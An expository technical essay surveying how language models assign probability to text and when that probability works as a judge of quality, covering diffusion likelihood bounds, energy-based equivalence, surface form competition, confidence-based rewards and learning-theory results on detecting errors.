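Because masked diffusion varies how much of the text it hides, the model learns to fill in a text in any order. If its predictions are correct, every order gives the text the same probability. For the text "aa", going left to right gives 0.607 × 0.881 and going right to left gives 0.731 × 0.731, both about 0.534.

The training loss averages over these orders, and it provides a lower bound on the log-probability of a text:

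$$\log p(x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{t,M}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j \in M}\log p(x_j \mid x_{-M})\right]$$

In this formula, $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $M$ is a set of hidden positions that includes each position with probability $t$, and $x_{-M}$ is the visible text. If every order gives the text the same probability, the bound equals the log-probability. Dai and Du warn that a trained network's predictions may not fit any single distribution. For example, if the network gave 0.70 instead of 0.731 for the last step from right to left, aa would have a probability of 0.512 from right to left and 0.534 from left to right.

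The larger practical problem is estimating the average. At $t = 0.5$, the text aa has four equally likely patterns of hidden tokens. The quantity in the brackets is −1.63 with both tokens hidden, −0.63 with only the first hidden, −0.25 with only the second hidden, and 0 with neither hidden. The average is −0.63, which is the correct log-probability of aa, the logarithm of 0.534. But a single draw has a one in four chance of giving −1.63, which is the true value for ba, a text only about a third as probable. A text of 500 tokens has $2^{500}$ patterns, so a program can only sample a few of them.

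Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, describe how this noise disrupts reinforcement learning. The usual method samples several answers, checks them with a verifier, and makes the correct ones more likely. To control the size of the change, it compares each answer's log-probability under the current model and an earlier reference model. A next-token model gives both numbers exactly, but for a diffusion model, researchers substitute estimates of the bound. Because the usual method keeps pushing up a correct answer's score no matter how far it has already risen, it can amplify errors in these estimates and make training unstable.

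To fix this, they calculate from the reward how far the score should move, and push it only by the gap that remains. If the score has overshot, the push reverses. They also use the same random masks for both models so that part of the noise cancels, much as diffusion classifiers for images use the same noise for every label. The method did much better than earlier reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models on planning tasks, and was competitive with them on mathematics. This is only indirect evidence that noisy scores do harm, because a rule for when to stop pushing might also help a model with exact scores.

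Diffusion models can write faster than next-token models by filling in several tokens per pass, but this makes sampling less accurate. If a model samples both tokens of the four-text language at once and independently, it writes ab 16 per cent of the time instead of 7. Filling in fewer tokens per pass reduces the error but is slower.

### Contrastive scores

A contrastive model learns how much more common an example is among the real data than among the comparison examples. In the four-text language, if the comparison examples contain all four texts equally often, this ratio ranks them in order of probability. If instead 70 per cent of the comparison examples are aa and each of the other texts makes up 10 per cent, the ratio is 0.534 / 0.7, or 0.76, for aa and 0.197 / 0.1, or 1.97, for ba. The most probable text, aa, then scores lower than ba because it is so common among the comparison examples.

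A developer who knows how often each text occurs among the comparison examples can correct for this. Dai and Du show that the corrected score is an energy, and that the partition function cancels when the model only has to pick the real example out of a group. When the comparison examples are wrong answers, the uncorrected ratio may be more useful for judging, because it is the ratio used in Bayes' rule.

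### Next-token models as energy-based models

Blondel and colleagues prove that next-token models, which normalise at every token, correspond one to one with energy-based models, which rate whole texts. For any energy-based model over texts of limited length, there is a next-token model that gives each text the same probability as the energy-based model does, and the reverse also holds.

The link is a formula for the score that the next-token model gives to each possible token $y$ after a context $s$, before it turns these scores into probabilities:

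$$q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{y'} e^{q(s, y')}$$

The first term, $r(s, y)$, is the immediate reward for adding the token. The second is the value of $s \oplus y$, the context with $y$ appended. This value is a log-sum-exp, a soft maximum over everything that could come next. A token that ends the text has no second term.

In the four-text language, all the reward can arrive with the second token, so the immediate reward for the first is zero. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

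- After "a", the possible rewards are 2 and 0, so the value is $\log(e^2 + e^0) = 2.127$.
- After "b", they are 1 and 1, so the value is $\log(e^1 + e^1) = 1.693$.
- The two possible first tokens therefore score 2.127 and 1.693, which gives $P(a) = 8.39 / 13.83 = 0.607$.
- After "a", the second tokens score 2 and 0, which gives another "a" a probability of $7.39 / 8.39 = 0.881$.

Multiplying 0.607 by 0.881 gives 0.534 for aa, as the energy-based model did. The value at the start is $\log 13.83$, the logarithm of the partition function.

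The average reward is 1 after either first token, so a rule based on averages would treat them alike. The next-token model gives "a" a higher probability because it can lead to the best text. The probability of each token already reflects how good the texts that begin with it are.

Converting a next-token model to rewards takes little compute. The same formula gives $r(s, y) = q(s, y) - V(s \oplus y)$, which requires one sum over the vocabulary at each position of a given text, and these sums can run in parallel. An even simpler option is to use the text's log-probability as its reward, which makes the partition function 1. Converting rewards to a next-token model takes far more compute because the value of each context depends on the values of all the longer contexts that could follow it. The score of the first token therefore depends on every possible ending, and there are about $10^{94}$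 endings for the 20-token texts above.

Adding up takes most of the computation. With the four texts in alphabetical order, the running totals of their probabilities are 0.534, 0.607, 0.803 and 1. All the texts that begin with "a" are next to each other, so one subtraction gives the probability of that beginning, and dividing 0.534 by 0.607 gives the probability that another "a" follows. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses this standard method to recover next-token probabilities from a distribution over whole texts. An energy function gives the unnormalised weight of any single text but none of the running totals.

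Training doesn't require the conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that if the functions are unrestricted, next-token training and energy-based training on the same data reach the same minimum loss and the same distribution. They tested this on vocabularies and texts small enough to compute the partition function exactly, using a network with two-way attention for the energies and a left-to-right network for next-token prediction. Across several model sizes, the two losses fell at nearly the same rate and reached the same minimum. They argue that next-token training is therefore not inherently short-sighted, and that a model that fails to plan has failed to reach the minimum.

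The correspondence also clarifies what reinforcement learning does to a language model. Developers usually reward good responses and penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model. With the penalty at unit strength, the ideal result is an energy-based model:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x, y)}$$

The imaginary model answers 391 to "What is 17 times 23?" with a probability of 0.684. A reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others would ideally raise this to 0.855. Sampling directly from the ideal model is usually impractical, so training adjusts a next-token model to approximate it, in effect turning a way of scoring responses into a way of writing them.

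Blondel and colleagues bound how far apart the two models can be when the token scores contain errors. The models' KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most $2T$ times the largest error in any token score, where $T$ is the number of tokens. If that error is 0.01, the bound is 0.04 for two tokens but 10 for 500 tokens, which is too loose to guarantee much about a long proof.

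An unrestricted function is in effect a table with an entry for every context. A real network has a limited size, and the next-token network has the harder task. Its output must reflect the immediate reward and the value of every possible continuation, using only the tokens so far. An energy network only has to score a finished text, with attention in both directions. Blondel and colleagues leave the formal comparison of these two tasks to future work, but an earlier result shows that the difference in difficulty can be very large.

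### Easy to check, hard to predict

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, built their argument on satisfiability, the problem of finding true and false values that make a logical formula true. It is the standard example of a problem where checking a proposed answer is fast but finding one may take a long search, as Maier (2026) explains in *Knowing the Answer Is Not Solving the Problem*. One of their formulas is

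$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

which requires that $A_1$ is true, $A_2$ is false or $A_3$ is true, and also that $A_1$ is true or $A_4$ is false. The string 1101 makes $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_4$ true and $A_3$ false, and this satisfies the formula.

In a hypothetical language, every text is a formula followed by values that satisfy it, and all the satisfying strings for a formula are equally likely. A program can easily check whether a text belongs to the language by substituting the values into the formula. An energy function can run this check and give every invalid text a probability of zero.

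A next-token model has to predict the first digit straight after the formula. Of the 16 possible strings, 11 satisfy the formula above, and 8 of those begin with 1, so the correct probability that the first digit is 1 is 8/11, or about 0.73. Counting the strings one by one works for four variables, but with 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ strings, too many to count this way.

Some formulas might allow faster counting, but Lin and colleagues show that no method is likely to be fast for all of them. One can add a variable to any formula and make it the first digit. If this variable is 0, the new formula requires the other variables to be 0, so it always has at least one solution. If it is 1, the new formula requires the original formula to be true. The probability that the first digit is 1 is therefore above zero exactly when the original formula has a solution, so a model that computed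 this probability quickly would also solve satisfiability quickly.

Lin and colleagues conclude that no compact next-token model can compute the right probabilities for this language. "Compact" means that the number of parameters and the computing time grow no faster than some polynomial in the length of the text. The result assumes, as is widely believed, that programs can't solve satisfiability in polynomial time, even with precomputed hints of polynomial size. Under that assumption, more data or longer training would not help, because no suitable parameters exist. For some languages of this kind, a compact next-token model can't even approximate all the probabilities to within any constant factor. If it gives every valid text a nonzero probability, it must also score some invalid text at least as high as a valid one.

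New algorithms for satisfiability have not overturned this. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. But a subexponential running time can still grow faster than any polynomial. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm the same week. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even its faster version amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

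The theorem concerns very long texts and the hardest formulas, and Lin and colleagues don't know whether most languages that are easy to check have the same problem. The barrier also depends on how we get a judgement from the model. Suppose each text consists of a formula, a random string of digits and then the word "valid" or "invalid". A next-token model can give each possible digit equal probability. The verdict comes after both the formula and the digits, so predicting it only takes the easy check, and the barrier disappears even though the objective is the same. For these problems, next-token prediction makes solutions hard to produce but leaves them easy to judge, which is the opposite of the original suspicion. The barrier still applies if we use the probability of the text itself as the judgement.

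A checker can also extend what a next-token model can produce. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P and NP differ, there is a fast next-token model and a fast check for which no other fast next-token model can generate exactly the first model's passing outputs. Sampling from the first model and discarding failures does produce them, but it may mean discarding a huge number of drafts. According to *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), linguists made a related move in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step rules for building an expression with simpler descriptions of what makes one good.

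In pilot experiments by Lin and colleagues, energy-based models predicted unseen text worse than comparable next-token models, despite being more powerful in theory. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the architecture, the training method or the optimisation. They also tested a hybrid, which multiplied the probability from a pretrained next-token model by a learned correction for the whole text. In tests with two kinds of network on three collections of text, the hybrid performed slightly but consistently better than the next-token model alone.

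### Hidden reasoning

Lin and colleagues describe another way around the barrier, in which a next-token model writes hidden text before the visible text. The model could choose values for the variables, write a formula that those values satisfy, and then delete the values. Every formula it outputs would have a solution, and sampling would be easy. Scoring would be hard, because the probability of a formula is a sum over all the hidden values that could have led to it. Adding the hidden text after the visible text instead gives the model no extra power.

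They place models that write out an analysis before continuing a text in this family, and today's reasoning models work the same way. For such a model, the probability of answering 391 is the sum of the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that ends in 391. The model can still give an exact score to the answer together with one particular chain, but that score mostly reflects the chain's wording. In practice, the probability can be estimated by sampling many chains and counting how many end in 391. If 70 out of 100 do, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05.

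## Why the most probable answer need not be the best

A next-token model can compute the exact log-probability it assigns to a finished text, but this only measures how likely people are to write it. Probability can differ from quality because an answer's probability is split among its many phrasings, because longer texts have lower probability, and because people often write things that are wrong.

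### One answer, many phrasings

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to answers to "What is the capital of France?"

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.35 |
| Paris | 0.30 |
| the city of Paris | 0.15 |
| It is Paris | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

Choosing the single most probable string gives Lyon, even though the model assigns a total probability of 0.60 to answers that mean Paris. Sampling would give Paris 60 per cent of the time. The error comes from the selection rule, since the model puts most of its probability on the right city.

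*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and gave examples from GPT-3. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, the model gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." a lower one. Another question was why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first was about 55 times as probable, though both are good explanations. The wrong answer, "it was crowded", was more probable than either.

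Competition between strings with the same meaning can't always change which answer ranks first. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, derived a simple test for multiple-choice questions. The top answer can change only if the probability left for all other strings is larger than the gap between the top two options. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if every other string meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45 and "whirlpool bath" would still rank first. For "Paris" and "Lyon" above, the gap is 0.05 and the remainder is 0.35, which is enough to reverse the order.

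### Longer texts and empty translations

Each extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation has only one token, the marker that ends the text. If the model gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start, the empty translation is more probable than the good one.

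Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that this happens in real translation models. Translation programs normally use beam search, which can miss the most probable translation because it keeps only a few promising partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote an exact search, which always finds it. Adding tokens can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found.

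Exact search, which finds the translation a model considers most probable, returned an empty translation for 51.8 per cent of 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, it almost always did. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, and these errors made its output usable. A larger model did better, but the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

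A long sentence has a huge number of acceptable translations, which divide the probability between them, while there is only one empty translation. But this can't fully explain why the empty translation would be the most probable, because a model that fitted human translations perfectly would give it almost no probability.

### Common errors

A model can fit its training text perfectly and still rank a wrong answer first. Suppose 55 per cent of people writing about Australia's capital call it "Sydney" and 45 per cent call it "Canberra". A perfect model of their writing gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55, and more data from the same writers would only make that figure more precise. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretrained models make errors even when the training data contains none, and they expect the errors and half-truths in real text to raise the error rate.

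### What the repairs assume

Adding up the probabilities of every phrasing of "Paris" gives that answer a total of 0.60. This requires a complete list of phrasings, which Wiegreffe and colleagues point out is rarely available. A program can instead sample many answers and group those with the same meaning, but the resulting estimate is noisy. Neither method helps with common errors, because a wrong answer such as "Sydney" can still have the highest total.

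Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes most of the penalty for length. In the translation example, the good translation averages −0.36 per token and the empty one −6.91, so the good one scores higher. But averaging assumes that quality is spread evenly over the tokens. A single wrong digit in a 500-token solution might have a probability of 0.01 where the right one has 0.9. The error lowers the total log-probability by 4.5 but the average by only 0.009, and slightly more conventional wording elsewhere could easily outweigh that.

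Stahlberg and Byrne tried this repair on the roughly half of their test sentences for which the slower search finished. It raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, but beam search without the correction scored 37.0. The most probable translations were now about the right length, but they were still no better than those from beam search, which often failed to find the most probable one.

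The remaining repair divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{question})}{p(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after a question about how to submerge oneself in water and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, while "puddle" has 0.01 and 0.001. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 200 for "whirlpool bath" and 10 for "puddle", so the rarer phrase wins. By Bayes' rule, this ranks answers by how probable they make the question, as a generative classifier would if it treated all answers as equally common. The correction therefore assumes that an answer's general popularity is no evidence for it. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that this creates a new competition, now among questions, since an answer that fits many questions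 makes each one less probable.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring rules on 16 sets of questions. The ratio did best or tied for best on 62.5 to 86.7 per cent of them, depending on the size of the model. The table shows the percentage of questions the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly in five of the sets.

| Questions | Raw probability | Divided by length | Divided by neutral probability |
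|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

As its assumptions suggest, the ratio fails when an answer's neutral probability is itself evidence of whether the answer is correct. HellaSwag's wrong endings came from an older language model and tend to be on topic but odd in themselves. An odd ending is improbable after any prompt, so dividing by the neutral probability discards useful evidence that it is wrong. The ratio also discards useful evidence in ARC Easy, where many correct answers are stock phrases with a high neutral probability.

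To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. The model scored the same effect after each of two possible causes, instead of scoring the causes themselves, so no phrasings could compete. They concluded that competition was the main reason for the poor results of raw probability. Their figures support this less clearly, because those results improved at only four of the eight model sizes and got worse at three, including the largest. The reversed questions may also have been less natural, which would hide some of the benefit.

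Another approach is to show the model the options and ask for a letter, which leaves very little probability for other strings. With two worked examples in the prompt, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition from other strings could have changed at most 5 per cent of the answers of instruction-tuned models. But showing the options did not always improve accuracy. Two models with only next-token training, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when they did not see the options, even though the options then had the least probability. Dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt improved accuracy when models did not see the options, but generally reduced it for the strongest instruction-tuned models. The best way to read out a model's answer therefore depends on its post-training, and a comparison of training objectives that used one method for every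 model could give a misleading result.

### Likelihood and quality can come apart

Researchers often compare generative models by likelihood, the average log-probability a model assigns to real data. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that likelihood is a poor guide to the quality of a model's output. A mixture that uses an excellent model of small photographs 1 per cent of the time and outputs random noise otherwise produces almost nothing useful. But it gives a real photograph at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does. This lowers the log-probability by at most 4.61, while the log-probabilities of different models can differ by thousands. By contrast, a program that replays stored training images produces perfect pictures but has very poor likelihood on new ones.

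The noisy mixture can still classify well, because Bayes' rule reweights its two parts by how probable each makes a given photograph. If the good model makes the photograph $e^{10}$ times as probable as the noise does, its weight rises from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. So a model that generates poor samples may still judge well, and its samples alone can't show whether it does.

The argument depends on long outputs. For a short answer, such as 391 to "What is 17 times 23?", mixing in 99 per cent nonsense would cut the probability from 0.684 to about 0.007, which any test would detect. Likelihood may also be more informative for large language models, since *Generative Frontiers* (2026) describes it as a useful guide to how well they will do after further training.

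Newer work on diffusion language models gives mixed evidence on whether likelihood tracks quality. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) reports a model with worse likelihood than a standard masked diffusion model but better text. However, it measured text quality by the probability another language model gave the text, which has all the faults described above. *DUEL* (2026) compared ways of sampling from masked diffusion models, using a strong language model as the judge. The measure used in the first paper agreed with the judge in only 8 of 14 decided comparisons, while the exact likelihood of the text under each sampling method agreed in all 14. This suggests that likelihood can be a good guide to quality when it is calculated for the procedure that generates the text.

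### Higher scores for unfamiliar data

A model can give higher probability to unfamiliar material than to new examples of the kind it was trained on, so its score may fail to warn of unfamiliar material. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher per image on average.

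The same thing happened with two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. It did not happen in reverse: a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. For a simplified version of their main model, Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the difference to the smaller variance of the house-number images.

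A biased coin shows how an unusual item can have the highest score. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but nobody will ever see it, because there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads. A judge that treated the highest score as a sign of normality would approve of the all-heads sequence when it should be suspicious of it.

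### Masked and diffusion models share the problem

All this follows from modelling the distribution of text, regardless of the order in which the model predicts tokens. A masked diffusion model with perfect predictions would give "Sydney" the same probability, 0.55, as a perfect next-token model. A masked model's pseudolikelihood is also computed from predictions of the same text, so a common error can still score well.

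Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images with the highest likelihood under diffusion models. They found blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images with different amounts of blur, likelihood correlated 97 per cent with how little information the image contained, as measured by its compressed file size.

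Scores from text diffusion models need the same corrections as scores from next-token models. *DiffScore* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a masked diffusion model to rate summaries and translations. It divides the score by the length of the text and, to separate faithfulness from fluency, subtracts the score that the text gets without its source. Two-way attention may improve the model's predictions, but the score still measures how people write rather than whether the text is correct.

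### When probability works as a judge

Probability works better when the scored text is short and has a fixed form. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a mathematics problem and a worked solution, and scored only the final answer, using the average probability the model gave to its tokens after reading the problem and the reasoning. The wording of the reasoning isn't scored, and the answer leaves little room for variation in phrasing or length.

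The main test, RewardMATH, gives the judge one correct and nine incorrect solutions to each problem, so a random choice is right 10 per cent of the time. The first four rows of the table all use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 7 billion parameters.

| Readout | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole solution, corrected for length | 2.07% |
| Prompted score out of five | 13.25% |
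| Probability of "yes" when asked if the solution is correct | 16.56% |
| Confidence in the final answer | 27.12% |
| Confidence in the final answer, 32-billion-parameter model | 40.17% |

Judging solutions by the probability of their whole text did far worse than chance, so the wrong solutions must regularly have had more probable wording than the right one. The same network did 13 times as well when judging used only the probability of the final answer. Across eight models, performance at this kind of judging correlated at 0.83 with the ability to solve mathematics problems. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the untrained readout beat all the trained reward models in the comparison, the best of which scored 37.27 per cent, although many of those models were smaller.

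The gain was smaller when the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own work. It wrote 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a standard test. Choosing the solution whose answer had the highest confidence score gave 72.2 per cent accuracy, against 55.8 for the most probable solution. But taking the most common final answer, without using any scores, gave 78.2, and weighting those votes by confidence raised this only to 79.2. Counting votes adds up probability over different chains of reasoning, so most of the benefit came from that sum rather than from the confidence score.

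A model's confidence can also be high for a mistake that is consistent with the steps before it. If the earlier steps of a solution lead to 381, a model may give 381 a probability close to 1, whether or not the multiplication is right. Further training can reduce this problem. Du and colleagues trained the smaller model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using a method that treats ratios of probabilities as rewards. They chose the pairs in which the model's confidence in the correct answer exceeded its confidence in the wrong one by the most. After two rounds, the model was much better at judging solutions, with its RewardMATH score up from 27.12 to 38.72 per cent, but barely better at solving problems, with its accuracy up from 71.2 to 71.4 per cent. Examples of errors don't explain the improvement in judging by themselves, because the same method with randomly chosen pairs raised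 the RewardMATH score only to 29.19, about as far as two rounds of training on correct solutions alone (29.81). Du and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing the pairs by confidence, the same signal that the readout uses.

Later methods use probability to compare an answer with one known to be correct. *RLPR* (2025) takes the model's reasoning, replaces its answer with the reference answer, and uses the probability of the reference as a reward. Multiplying the token probabilities made the reward too sensitive to synonyms, so the method averages them instead. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their average is 0.60, while the length-corrected product is 0.20. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) measures how probable the reference answer is when the model is given its own answer as context, which gives partial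 credit for near matches. Both methods extend training to subjects where a program can't easily check answers, but they still rely on whoever supplied the reference to judge what is correct.

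## Learning to reject errors from correct text alone

Pretraining text isn't labeled as right or wrong. Even if every sentence were correct, it isn't obvious how a model could learn from the text what to reject. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, usually with no limit on the learner's computing power or the amount of text. A proof that such a learner must fail applies to next-token, masked and diffusion training, since all three learn from the same text.

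### Working out the language from examples

Mark Gold set out the problem in 1967 as identification in the limit. A language here is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements of arithmetic. The learner has a countable list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. An opponent picks one of them and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string the learner guesses the language, and nobody tells it whether it is right. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it never knows that it has reached that point.

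*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which the first language contains the multiples of 1, the second the multiples of 2, and so on. Suppose the opponent picks the even numbers and starts with 12, 8 and 20. The 8 rules out the multiples of 3, and a later 6 would rule out the multiples of 4. But no even number can rule out the multiples of 1, because they include every whole number. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, quote Gold making the same point, that when a guess is too large, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong".

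In this collection, a learner can avoid the difficulty by guessing the smallest number seen so far. For the even numbers, the guess is right once 2 appears and never changes after that. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when every candidate has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that are not all in any smaller candidate inside it. For the even numbers, 2 alone is enough, because any candidate that contains 2 contains every even number.

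Many simple collections have no such sets. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a collection of arithmetic progressions that includes all the integers and, for each starting point, the integers from there up. The opponent shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", which it must eventually do because that may be the answer. The opponent then shows −2 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −2 up", and repeats this step forever with lower starting points. Every integer eventually appears, so the correct answer is "all integers", but the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses. At any stage, such as after seeing every integer from −3 to 50, the learner has no grounds for deciding whether −4 is an error.

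### Producing valid strings is easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task from naming the language to producing new strings from it. From some point on, every string the learner outputs must belong to the language and must not have appeared already. With progressions, two examples are enough. If 7 and 10 belong to the language, so do 13, 16 and 19, whatever the progression's step size and starting point.

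They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. At step $t$, their method takes the first $t$ candidates and keeps those that contain all the examples so far. It then narrows these to the candidates that are contained in every earlier one it kept. The remaining candidates form a nested series, and the method generates from the last and smallest. The true language eventually joins this series permanently, because any earlier candidate that lacks one of its strings is removed when that string appears as an example. From then on, the smallest candidate is either the true language or a subset of it, so every string in it is valid.

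Suppose the true language is the even numbers and the first four examples are 8, 12, 16 and 20. Of the first four candidates, the multiples of 1, 2 and 4 contain all four examples, so the method generates from the multiples of 4. It outputs 4, which is valid even though the guess is wrong. Guessing too small a language is harmless to a generator because everything in the smaller language is still valid, but a judge that relied on the same guess would reject valid numbers such as 2 and 6.

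### Detecting errors is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues asked whether a learner could tell if a language model makes errors. In their setup, the opponent also chooses a set of strings that represents everything the model can output, and the learner may ask whether any particular string is in the set. From some point on, the learner must correctly say whether the set contains any invalid strings. They proved that, for a countable collection of languages, this is possible exactly when identification is possible.

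In the simple half of the proof, a learner that has identified the language can detect errors by checking all possible strings in order for one that the model outputs but the language lacks. The other half turns a detector into an identifier. The learner takes each candidate language that contains all the examples so far and gives it to the detector as if it were a model's output. If the candidate contains invalid strings, the detector eventually flags it. If it lacks a valid string, the learner rules it out when that string appears among the examples. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests is the true language.

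Karbasi and colleagues add that no detector exists for the multiples. This is a slip, because the smallest-number rule identifies the language, so a detector exists by their own theorem. Detection is impossible for the arithmetic progressions, however.

The theorem concerns a verdict on all of a model's outputs together. For any single string, the trivial rule of rejecting it until it appears in the text is eventually right. But at any given moment, this rule also rejects every valid string that hasn't appeared yet, so it is no use for judging new answers.

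### What marked errors change

In a second version of the game, the opponent goes through all possible strings and labels each one valid or invalid. Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector then exists for every countable collection. Their detector checks whether the model outputs any string already labeled invalid, so it learns nothing about unlabeled strings.

Gold showed that labels make every countable collection of languages identifiable, so labels can also support judgements about new strings. The learner guesses the first candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate differs from the true language on at least one string, and the learner rejects it when the label for that string arrives. If the true language is the integers from −3 up, the label "invalid" on −4 rules out the candidate "all integers".

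A learner can also identify a language by asking whether particular strings are valid. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) proves that this works for any countable collection of languages. This setup resembles reinforcement learning with a verifier, in which a model tries answers and a program checks them.

Errors without marks are much less useful. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, gave the learner pairs of strings, one valid and one invalid, without showing which was which. Suppose one candidate contains the strings $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the other $b_1, b_2, \dots$, with none in common. A single correct example tells them apart, but the pairs $\{a_1, b_1\}, \{a_2, b_2\}, \dots$ fit both for ever. When the data contain no mistakes, unmarked pairs identify strictly fewer collections than correct text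 alone. (Despite the title, this is not contrastive training, where the model knows which example is the real one.)

### When good generation implies good judgement

Kalai and colleagues appear to contradict all this. They argue that generating valid text is harder than judging whether a text is valid, while the results above make generation the easier task. Their argument applies the cut-off readout, with its cut-off of one over the number of plausible errors, to a test that is half valid texts and half random errors. The full bound is

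$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is invalid and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of the test that the readout gets wrong. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid texts and plausible errors. The last term, $\delta$, compares the total probability of all the texts above the cut-off under the model with their total probability in the training data.

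The bound assumes that the training text is free of errors, and it is informative only if errors far outnumber valid texts and $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off.

The proof follows from the two kinds of mistake the readout can make:

- It can accept an error. Any error it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates these errors at least as often as they turn up among random errors.
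- It can reject a valid text. If it rejects 30 per cent of the valid texts in the test, then about 30 per cent of the model's own output also lies below the cut-off, give or take $\delta$. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that output, since there are $|V|$ of them with a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each. The rest must be errors.

A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The readout therefore rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With $\delta$ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 per cent.

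The two sets of results are compatible, partly because the learners have different information. In Kalai and colleagues' classification problem, the learner gets labelled errors. If it can't separate valid from invalid texts even with those labels, as with the birthdays of strangers, a model pretrained on valid text alone will make errors too. Karbasi and colleagues' learner has no labelled errors, so it can fail even when the rule is as simple as "everything from −3 up".

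The bound is also weak for narrow generators. A model that always writes the same true sentence never makes an error. If that sentence makes up a thousandth of the training text, $\delta$ is 0.999 and the bound falls to zero. A model has to be good at judging sentences to write well only if it spreads its probability roughly as the training text does.

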